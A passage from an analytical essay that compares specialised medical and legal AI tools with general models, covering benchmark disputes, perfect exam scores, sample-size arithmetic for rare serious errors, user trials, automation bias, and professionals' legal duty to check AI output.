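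Both companies objected to HealthBench's scoring. OpenEvidence said one of its answers scored 20% worse because it lacked a particular email header. Peter Bonis, chief medical officer at Wolters Kluwer Health, told Palmer that automated graders "tend to reward family resemblance", meaning they favour answers from similar models.

OpenEvidence also alleged a conflict of interest. It said the NYU researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing product, and that the paper appeared after it refused. The researchers submitted the paper on 1 December 2025, so the allegation depends partly on whether OpenEvidence had refused before then. The company asked the journal's editors for a retraction and a public apology. Oermann replied that his team stood by its results and had disclosed the authors' interests as the journal required. A conflict of interest could have influenced which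 questions the researchers chose, but it is less likely to have affected the ratings, because the doctors didn't know which system they were rating.

### OpenEvidence ahead on its own users' questions

Three days after the NYU paper came out, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, and less than two weeks later the researchers posted a preprint with the opposite result. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 on 620 questions from OpenEvidence's users. The general models could search the web.

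The researchers matched 149 doctors to questions in their own specialties. Each doctor saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and said which was better in five respects, including accuracy and clinical usefulness. The main score was:

win difference = (comparisons won − comparisons lost) ÷ all comparisons

| System | Win difference, accuracy | Win difference, clinical usefulness |
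|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7% | +29.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1% | +3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5% | −13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1% | −19.4% |

Many comparisons ended in a tie. Doctors found OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45.0% of comparisons and less accurate in 14.7%, which leaves about 40% with no preference.

OpenEvidence supplied the study's questions, emailed the survey to 12,000 doctors and, according to Spichak, paid those who took part. Only 149 of the doctors it contacted (1.2%) completed the survey, and 78 of them had OpenEvidence accounts. However, none of the researchers worked for the company. They fixed their analysis in advance, carried it out without knowing which system was which, and published the questions, answers and ratings.

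OpenEvidence also led in two checks for possible bias. Its lead was smaller among doctors without an account. On 187 questions from HealthBench, which didn't come from its users, it had a win difference of 14.1% for accuracy.

A more basic limitation is that the study measured which answer doctors thought was more accurate, not how often either was wrong. Doctors took a median of 127 seconds per comparison to read two answers and give five ratings, which is too little time to check many facts. If both answers left out the same drug interaction, a doctor could rate them equal.

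Answer length also affected the ratings. Every system had a positive win difference for accuracy when its answer was longer, and GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83.4% of its comparisons. OpenEvidence's largest lead, 38.8%, was for the quality of its sources, but the doctors in the main analysis didn't see the answers' citations and could judge only the sources mentioned in the text.

### Why the two studies disagree

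The two studies differed in almost every part of their design:

| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the doctors' questions | NYU's internal GPT | OpenEvidence |
| Number and length | 100, mostly short | 620, far longer |
| Doctors rating the answers | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Rated each answer alone | Compared two answers |
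| Better rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

In each study, doctors had originally put the questions to one kind of system, and systems of that kind were rated better. Doctors may ask each kind of tool different questions. Rodman, for example, uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose but takes difficult cases to a general model. A company that studies its users' questions can also adapt its product to them.

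The studies' results also differed on HealthBench, so the origin of the questions can't be the whole explanation. The general models did better when AI models graded the answers, while OpenEvidence did better when doctors compared them. The two studies used different samples and partly different model versions, but the difference in grading probably mattered too.

Feng and colleagues found some support for Bonis's view of automated graders. When they asked GPT-5.5 to judge the same pairs of answers, it strongly favoured its own, and its rankings had a slightly negative correlation with the doctors' (−0.2). But the AI judges generally agreed with the doctors about which system was best, so this bias may not explain the NYU result.

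A fairer comparison would give both sets of doctors' questions to the same systems and have the same specialists rate the answers. Until someone does that, neither study is strong evidence that one kind of system is better at answering doctors' questions in general.

### Fewer severe errors by clinical products

The best evidence for specialised medical products comes from Wu and colleagues' benchmark of specialist consultations. Their July 2026 results cover four clinical products that use retrieval, which Palmer lists as OpenEvidence, Doximity, Amboss and Glass Health. These products' advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9% to 24.6% for the general models. The differences among the four products were small enough to be due to chance.

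This test is more useful than a preference rating because specialists had decided beforehand which actions were appropriate for each patient. Every system did worse when the researchers changed details that shouldn't affect the recommendations, but here too the clinical products did better, with a smaller drop in performance than the general models.

Built-in instructions may explain part of the products' lead. The prompt asking for complete recommendations raised the general models' scores but lowered the clinical products' scores, probably because the companies had already built similar instructions into them. Even with that prompt, the clinical products as a group did better than the four best general models. Retrieval is the feature the four products are known to share, so their lead is better evidence for retrieval and careful design than for fine-tuning.

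The companies chose whether to take part, which could also have affected the results. Most makers of clinical tools don't offer an API, which would let software submit questions automatically. The researchers therefore began by typing questions into the products by hand, and they sent each company its results. They later published sample cases and their grading criteria, which persuaded more companies to provide access. UpToDate Expert AI is not in the results. Nadler told Palmer that OpenEvidence grants access case by case and wants a say in how researchers run their tests.

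Every product the researchers tested both by hand and through the API scored higher through the API. Most of the API tests came later, so the products may have improved in the meantime. The API version could also differ from the one doctors use.

Doximity's product scored highest, and its rival disputed the result. Nadler told Lazarus (2026), in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw*, that a rigorous study wouldn't allow AI systems "with perfect memories" to be tested again. Wu and colleagues had kept some cases private to detect memorised answers, and none of the systems did suspiciously well on the public cases alone. But that check wouldn't detect a change that raised scores on both public and private cases. For example, a company that had seen the grading criteria could instruct its product to include more follow-up and monitoring. If the company made the same change for doctors,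 it could also improve their patients' care.

The benchmark didn't assess citations, which are one of the main reasons to use such a product. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. None was confirmed as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors. That record is a clear advantage over general models that answer from memory and invent references. But the study didn't test whether the references supported OpenEvidence's claims.

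### What a perfect exam score can tell us

In August 2025, OpenEvidence reported a score of 100% on the US medical licensing exam, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*. By September 2026, the company had announced that its new model, Darwin, was the first to get a perfect score on MedQA, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*.

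TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* reports that Darwin answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly, while Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 99.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 99.1%. These percentages correspond to two, five and six wrong answers. Darwin's lead over Claude could easily be chance, and a difference of so few questions gives a hospital little reason to choose one of these models over another.

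A perfect score doesn't mean that a model never makes mistakes, even on exam questions. If its errors are independent, then:

chance of a perfect score = (1 − error rate)⁶⁶⁰

A model that gets one such question in 1,000 wrong would have a 52% chance of a perfect score. A model with an error rate of 0.45% would have a 5% chance. The result suggests that Darwin's error rate on similar questions is below about 0.45%, provided it hadn't seen the test questions.

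Contamination is as much of a concern here as in the NYU study. Any faulty questions would also make the score harder to interpret, because a model gets credit only for matching the answer key, even where the key is wrong. MedQA's full test set has about twice as many questions as the 660 used here, so the result also depends on how OpenEvidence chose them.

The score still indicates basic medical knowledge. A model that got many of these questions wrong would be a poor choice for a hospital, and none of the four did. But exams of this kind can no longer show which of the four is best. They also provide little evidence of whether a model would warn a patient taking warfarin about ibuprofen when no answer option mentions bleeding.

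OpenEvidence reported that Darwin also beat the three general models on MedXpertQA, HealthBench Professional and Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Those tests leave more room for improvement, so a lead on them could mean more. But the company ran the comparisons itself, and it cautioned that the benchmarks test models working alone, whereas doctors use the models to support their own judgment.

Most doctors can't use Darwin, because OpenEvidence offers it as a research preview to institutional partners and researchers. The default model for doctors is Osler, which answers in under five seconds. Two other models, Sackett and Snow, search more extensively and take about 30 seconds and five minutes respectively. Darwin's perfect score doesn't measure the accuracy of any of these three models.

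### Legal research tools in 2024

The best-known test of legal products is the study by Magesh and colleagues. They wrote more than 200 questions and registered the set before testing. The questions covered legal doctrine, simple facts, recent changes in the law, and differences between courts, and some contained false premises. The researchers reviewed the answers by hand and counted both false and misgrounded answers as hallucinations.

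Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, did best, answering 65% of questions accurately and hallucinating on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, the general model in the comparison, hallucinated on 43%. In one answer, the Westlaw tool invented a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules under which certain deadlines limit a court's power to hear a case.

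A low hallucination rate can mislead when many of a product's answers are incomplete. A third product, Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, hallucinated in 17% of its answers, about as rarely as Lexis+ AI. But more than 60% of its answers were incomplete, meaning that they were refusals or lacked citations. More than two in five of the remaining answers contained hallucinations.

The questions were deliberately difficult, so the rates probably overstate how often lawyers would have seen errors in everyday work. The ranking of the products is more reliable than the exact rates, since all of them answered the same questions.

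### Changed claims and changed products

Sellers had promised much more than the study found. A Thomson Reuters executive said in February 2024 that retrieval reduced hallucinations in the Westlaw tool "to nearly zero". LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* used archived web pages to track changes in such claims. LexisNexis later replaced "Hallucination-Free" with "Trustworthy" in the title of a post about its citations. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in 2023, had said that its CoCounsel assistant did not make up facts. Thomson Reuters later spoke of reducing hallucinations and told users to verify everything.

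Some lawyers had relied on the earlier promises. In one US case, a party quoted the LexisNexis post to explain why it had trusted the product, and the attorney was fined $3,500. However, LLRX found little evidence that Harvey ever promised hallucination-free answers, and Harvey published its own hallucination rate in 2024.

According to LLRX, the companies objected to the Stanford study but couldn't dispute its main finding that their products sometimes hallucinated. But LLRX considers the study too old to use against these products in 2026. Magesh and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't test newer models and methods, and LLRX argues that both legal products and general models have since become much better.

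Legal companies have updated their products since the 2024 tests, but today's general models are also far better than GPT-4 and can often search the web. Part of the legal products' advantage in 2024 may have come simply from having a search step, and a general model with search may have closed some of that gap. The 2024 rates therefore don't show whether a current legal product is more reliable than a current general model. They do show that a database of real cases wasn't enough to prevent false answers, and Das and colleagues' newer tests of retrieval systems support the same conclusion.

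Resaro's *Grounding Legal Research* describes an outside test of LawNet AI, a question-answering system that the Singapore Academy of Law built for its research platform. Among other risks, Resaro examined whether the system would give incorrect answers or leave out important legal qualifications. Tests like this can help a developer decide whether a product is ready for lawyers, but a firm choosing what to buy also needs to see how a general model handles the same questions.

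Few firms find it easy to compare a specialised product with a general model themselves. Stanford HAI reports that the large law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without developing "hard metrics", because checking the answers took so much work. A smaller firm could start with questions its lawyers have already researched, such as the deposit deadlines in the states where its clients rent. It would need to put the same questions to both systems and have a lawyer open every cited source without knowing which system gave the answer. It should also count refusals separately, so that a product that rarely answers doesn't appear to be the most accurate.

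## From test scores to advice people can depend on

The fifth premise of the case for fine-tuning is that gains on tests carry over to real questions. These gains may not carry over, because users ask about things the tests don't cover, leave out facts that a test question would supply, and misunderstand good answers. Most tests also have too few questions to reveal the rare errors that do the most damage.

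### What doctors ask

In October 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published the first large study of what clinicians ask an AI tool. Vishal Patel and colleagues analysed about 271 million queries to OpenEvidence from January 2024 to June 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), the queries came from 952,008 US clinicians, 556,200 of them physicians. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265.

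Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* reports that 51.9% of the queries concerned clinical decisions. *OpenEvidence* (2026), an article for French-speaking doctors, reports that 33.1% of physicians' questions were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis. It points out that most published evaluations concern diagnosis or licensing exams, so the reliability of these tools on treatments and doses is largely unknown.

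This matters because a test score depends on the mix of questions:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of questions of each kind × accuracy on that kind)

Suppose a tool correctly answers 95% of diagnosis questions and 80% of treatment questions (invented figures). It would score 90.5% on a test made up of 70% diagnosis and 30% treatment questions. Among the physicians' questions about these two subjects, the proportions are reversed, so the same tool would get about 84% right. A model fine-tuned mostly on exam questions, as MedGemma was for medical text, could improve much more on the test than on the questions doctors ask.

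Depending on the specialty, between 35% and 88% of queries also fell outside the doctor's own field, with the highest share in emergency medicine. Common Sense Family Doctor's *How are clinicians utilizing AI to answer medical questions?* (2026) reports that 70% of surgeons' queries were on nonsurgical topics. Some of these queries are part of ordinary practice, since surgeons' patients also have diabetes and heart disease. But a surgeon is less likely than a cardiologist to notice a wrong dose of a heart drug.

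Patel and colleagues described use but did not report whether the answers were right. They could not distinguish queries made during a visit from those made for preparation or general study, and they used a language model to sort the queries by purpose and topic. About 90% of users came back from one month to the next, but an editorial in *JAMA* warned that engagement is not evidence that patients benefit.

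Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the JAMA Network licenses content to the company. Patel and another author, Anupam Jena, also took part in the comparison by Feng and colleagues that favoured OpenEvidence. These ties would matter more if the study had judged the quality of the answers. The study covers only one platform, which is the main reason not to generalise from it. KevinMD's *Doctors using AI are not being replaced by it* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of AI searches on another medical reference tool were about diagnoses. A hospital would do better to test a tool on a sample of its own doctors' questions.

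Exam questions also supply the relevant findings, whereas a doctor has to decide what to look for. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a Mass General Brigham study in which chatbots were consistently worse at listing the possible causes a doctor considers early on (the differential diagnosis) than at naming the final diagnosis. Most models did better when they also received laboratory and imaging results. The researchers had switched off web search and reasoning, so current products may do better. The gap between the two tasks still suggests that a high score on complete cases overstates how useful a model is at the start of a case.

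### Scoring answers that have no single right option

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, comes closer to ordinary use than a multiple-choice exam. It has 5,000 health conversations, each with its own marking criteria. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the 48,562 criteria, which cover accuracy, completeness, communication, awareness of context and following instructions. A language model checks which criteria an answer meets. As in Yan and colleagues' LiveMedBench, the score is the share of the available positive points that the answer earns after any penalties.

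For the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, a list of criteria might give 10 points for warning about bleeding. It might give 5 points each for suggesting a safer painkiller, asking about other medicines, advising a call to the pharmacist and using plain language. An answer that does everything except warn about bleeding would then score 67% (20 out of 30), higher than the 50% for a less dangerous answer that gives the warning in plain language and does nothing else.

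HealthBench offers a partial remedy in HealthBench Consensus, a subset with only 34 criteria, which several physicians validated. These criteria cover critical behaviour, such as sending a person to emergency care. A hospital could treat such criteria as requirements and fail any answer that misses one, however well it does on the rest.

HealthBench's developers also looked at the worst of several answers to the same question. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case performance was a third lower and models were unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information. The models dated from early 2025, so the drop may have changed in size.

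Even HealthBench consists mostly of invented conversations. A language model generated them from situations that physicians had described, and real patients may be vaguer.

### Legal help for people without a lawyer

In November 2026, the testing company Vals AI and the investor NextLadder Ventures published an evaluation of 23 AI systems as a first point of contact for people with civil legal problems. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* describes the method. Legal-aid experts helped write 504 scenarios based on the law of six US states, and the published results use half of them. GPT-5 played the person seeking help, and the systems could ask it questions and search the web. An automated evaluator scored each conversation against the experts' criteria.

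The systems met 78% to 87% of the criteria for explaining the law, but only 30% to 50% of those for naming a specific service, such as a local legal-aid office or a court's self-help centre. Most gave a national directory instead. A tenant facing eviction would have to work out which of the listed organisations covers their county, perhaps with only days to respond to the court.

Qwen 3.8 Max came first with 76.37%, though its lead over the next two systems was within the margin of error. Vals AI set 80% as the threshold for a dependable first point of contact, and none of the 23 systems reached it. That threshold is a judgment, and a system that met 80% of the criteria could still omit a filing deadline.

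A model can have a high average score on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench* even if most of its answers are not fully correct. The benchmark has 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. As of 28 October 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5.1, met 75.4% of the criteria on average but met every criterion on only 26.3% of the questions. Having several criteria per question would roughly explain this gap. For example, a model with a 75% chance of meeting each of five independent criteria would meet all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵).

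Every model was better at explaining general rules than at applying them to the situation of the person asking. Models that asked more questions got credit for finding facts, but their legal guidance was no better. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, describes a new test of a related skill, recognising that information is missing. The test uses 1,860 scenarios under Singapore law.

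The largest gap on Immigration Bench concerned recent law. The models met 64.0% of the criteria on established law but only 7.3% of those on rules from 2025 and 2026. Fine-tuning on last year's immigration law would not close this gap. Web search narrows it, but the best model with search still met only 43.1% of the criteria on recent rules. Vals AI notes that the necessary knowledge is scattered across agency memos, immigration courts and legal practice.

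### How many good answers show that serious errors are rare

Suppose a hospital checks 100 answers from a medical model and finds no serious errors. By the same calculation as for Darwin's perfect exam score, a model with a true rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of this result. The test therefore rules out rates much above 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but not a rate of 2%. For larger numbers of answers, a simple approximation works well:

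highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of answers, if none has a serious error

To show that fewer than 1 answer in 1,000 has a serious error, the hospital has to check about 3,000 answers and find no serious errors. If it finds one, it has to check considerably more.

| Serious errors found | Highest plausible rate after 100 answers | Answers needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
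| 0 | 3.0% | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.2% | about 6,300 |

These figures hold only if the test questions are a random sample of what users ask. If the hospital tested 3,000 rewordings of 50 questions, it would learn little about how the model answers other questions. The figures also depend on reviewers noticing every serious error. If they notice only half, the hospital needs twice as many answers.

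It is harder still to show that fine-tuning has made serious errors rarer. If the base model makes a serious error in 2 of every 1,000 answers and the fine-tuned model in 1, a study that gave each model separate questions would need about 23,500 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. None of the comparisons of medical or legal models with their base models came near this size, so they can show improvements in average accuracy but not a reduction in rare, dangerous errors.

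Rare errors add up at the current scale of use. About 141 million of the OpenEvidence queries over two and a half years concerned clinical decisions. If 1 in 1,000 of the answers had contained a serious error, a rate chosen only for illustration, there would have been about 141,000 such answers. Doctors would have caught an unknown number of the errors.

### What happens when people use the models

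Researchers at the University of Oxford tested whether a model's medical knowledge helps the public. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, they gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

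| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people with a chatbot did no better than the control group on either measure. They often gave the model incomplete information, and they sometimes left a relevant condition it had suggested out of their final answer. A specialised model with more medical knowledge would fix neither problem, because the models already did well when given the whole scenario.

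The trial is limited because its participants were acting out written scenarios and weren't ill, and because all three models are now old. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details. But in the same trial, conversations with simulated patients did not predict how real people would do. That is a reason for caution about the civil legal evaluation, in which GPT-5 played the client.

Access to a model doesn't necessarily help professionals either. In a randomised trial with 50 doctors, those who could use a language model did not diagnose cases significantly better than those who had only conventional resources. The model alone scored higher than either group, so the doctors who could use it were not making full use of its answers.

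A study at 15 Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, had a better result. Penda and OpenAI built a tool on GPT-4o that read clinicians' notes during the visit and alerted them when it detected a possible mistake. The study covered 39,849 visits, and independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records. They found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who later said they felt no better did not differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the study was much closer to ordinary care than any exam is.

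The improvement came from a general model, so it didn't require fine-tuning. How the tool fitted into the clinicians' work may have mattered more. They didn't have to think of a question, and the tool already had their notes, which avoided the problem of missing information seen in the Oxford trial.

In a randomised trial, 127 law students worked on six legal tasks. They worked faster with AI on five of them. Students using the reasoning model o1-preview wrote better analysis but included some hallucinations. Work done with Vincent AI, a legal product with retrieval, contained about as many hallucinations as work done without AI. This is some evidence that retrieval still helps when people use the tool. None of these trials compared a specialised model with its base model, so they don't show whether an improvement from fine-tuning would reach patients or clients.

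### Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. An experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023 clearly demonstrated this bias. Twenty-seven radiologists graded mammograms after seeing a grade they believed came from an AI system. Some of the suggested grades were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
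|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. This is worrying for OpenEvidence because doctors early in their careers use it most and many queries fall outside the doctor's specialty. But reading a written answer differs from grading an image, and doctors can open the sources OpenEvidence cites.

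The *JAMA* editorial warned against taking a citation as proof that an answer is right. OpenEvidence's references are nearly always real, but UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports that its errors about medicines included a dangerously high dose and misread research.

Checking references takes time that doctors rarely have. In the study of OpenEvidence's references that found no confirmed fabrications, the tool gave an average of 33 references per prompt. At one minute each, checking them all would take more than half an hour. Common Sense Family Doctor cites a 2022 study in which 32% of doctors' clinical questions took more than five minutes to answer online, too long to be useful during a visit. A doctor who checks every reference therefore loses most of the benefit of the tool. Checking only the one or two sources behind the dose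 or the drug choice is more realistic.

Software can do part of the checking. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson report in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that, besides finding invented cases, GPT-5 with search tools caught 84.0% of the real cases cited for claims they don't support and 82.6% of the misquotations. A lawyer who relied on it alone would still miss about one in six of those two kinds of error, which are the slowest to find by hand.

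Neither kind of check reveals what an answer leaves out. For example, a pharmacist could confirm that every cited study of ibuprofen is real and accurately described without learning that the patient takes warfarin.

### Who has to check

In US law, the person who uses an answer has the duty to check it. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court filing, including people who represent themselves, certifies after reasonable inquiry that its legal arguments have a basis in law. According to the American Bar Association's 2024 guidance on generative AI, lawyers' duties of competence and honesty towards the court also cover work they do with AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task, but filing invented authorities is never acceptable.

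Courts have increased the penalties for filing false citations generated by AI. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In 2025, a special master in California ordered two law firms to pay about $31,100 in *Lacey v. State Farm*. About nine of the 27 citations in their brief were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The lawyer who prepared the outline had used Google Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's tools, so specialised legal products did not prevent the errors. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, also in 2025, a federal judge in Alabama considered fines insufficient. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

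Penalties have not stopped hallucinated citations from appearing in court filings. Liu and colleagues have identified more than 1,000 such filings, some from lawyers and some from people representing themselves. They note that courts' guides for self-represented people don't mention hallucinations or the penalties for them, and that many judgments are available only in paid databases. The duty to check citations is therefore hardest to meet for people who can't afford a lawyer.

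US regulation of clinical software also assumes that a professional checks the output. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must be for healthcare professionals, must not analyse medical images or signals, and must let professionals independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the recommendation itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026, particularly for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

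A tool that shows its sources is therefore more likely to qualify for the exemption. But the law requires only that a doctor be able to review the basis for the advice, and the mammogram experiment suggests that many doctors will follow it anyway. The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. A general chatbot can still fall outside the device rules, because those rules depend on how the maker intends the product to be used.

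EU law has no equivalent exemption for advice that a doctor can review. Software that its maker intends to inform decisions about diagnosis or treatment is generally a medical device of at least class IIa, which an outside body must assess. It moves to a higher class if its errors could cause serious harm or death. The EU's AI Act classifies AI in such devices as high-risk and adds requirements for data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were originally due to apply from August 2027, but the European Commission has proposed postponing them. As in the US, whether the device rules apply depends on the maker's stated purpose, so a patient in Paris can also ask a general chatbot about warfarin without the protection of these rules.

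### Dependable enough for whom

The same error rate can be acceptable for one reader and dangerous for another. If the aim is that people act on a serious error no more than once in 1,000 answers, the model's own error rate has to satisfy:

error rate ≤ 0.001 ÷ (share of serious errors that the reader misses)

The catch rates in this table are invented, but they show how much depends on the reader.

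| Reader | Serious errors caught | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean answers needed to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional who verifies | 90% | 1.0% | about 300 |
| Professional who does not | 30% | 0.14% | about 2,100 |
| Layperson | 5% | 0.11% | about 2,850 |

A tool is most useful to a professional who verifies its answers when each important statement has a source that is quick to check. A lawyer can work with a tool that is wrong fairly often if opening the cited case exposes the mistake. The 90% catch rate is too high for omissions, however, which made up more than 80% of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' medical benchmark. If a doctor catches 90% of false statements but only 30% of omissions, the overall catch rate falls to 42%, and the acceptable error rate to 0.17%. Verification then gives little more protection than a quick reading. Either the tool has to be tested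 for completeness, or the doctor needs a separate checklist of interactions and follow-up.

A professional who doesn't verify the AI's answers is closer to a layperson, especially outside their own field. A hospital could reasonably allow quick, unchecked use for background reading but require staff to check the source for any dose or change of treatment. Law firms have less evidence to base a policy on. Guha, Zhang and colleagues write in *There is no free benchmark* that little information exists about the performance and risks of widely marketed legal tools. In one legal research test by Vals AI from October 2025, the AI products scored 74% to 78% and a baseline group of lawyers scored 69%, with citations counting for 40% of the score. The result suggests that AI can match lawyers on average for such questions, but a firm also needs to know whether its lawyers would notice the tool's worst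 mistakes.

Laypeople need more from a model than other users do, and they are less able to check its answers. It has to prompt them for missing facts, put the urgent point first, recognise an emergency and direct them to help. Their alternative may be no help at all. According to Legal Services Corporation figures cited by EconoTimes, low-income Americans got inadequate help or none for 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. An imperfect model could improve on that, although participants in the Oxford study did no better with a chatbot than with their usual sources.

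How dependable an answer needs to be also varies with what the person will do next. A tenant who wants to know how long a California landlord has to return a deposit can reasonably rely on an answer that links to the current statute, because the rule is settled and a mistake is usually easy to correct. If the same tenant has an eviction hearing next week, the model should give the deadline for responding, name the court's self-help centre and tell the tenant to confirm the date there today.
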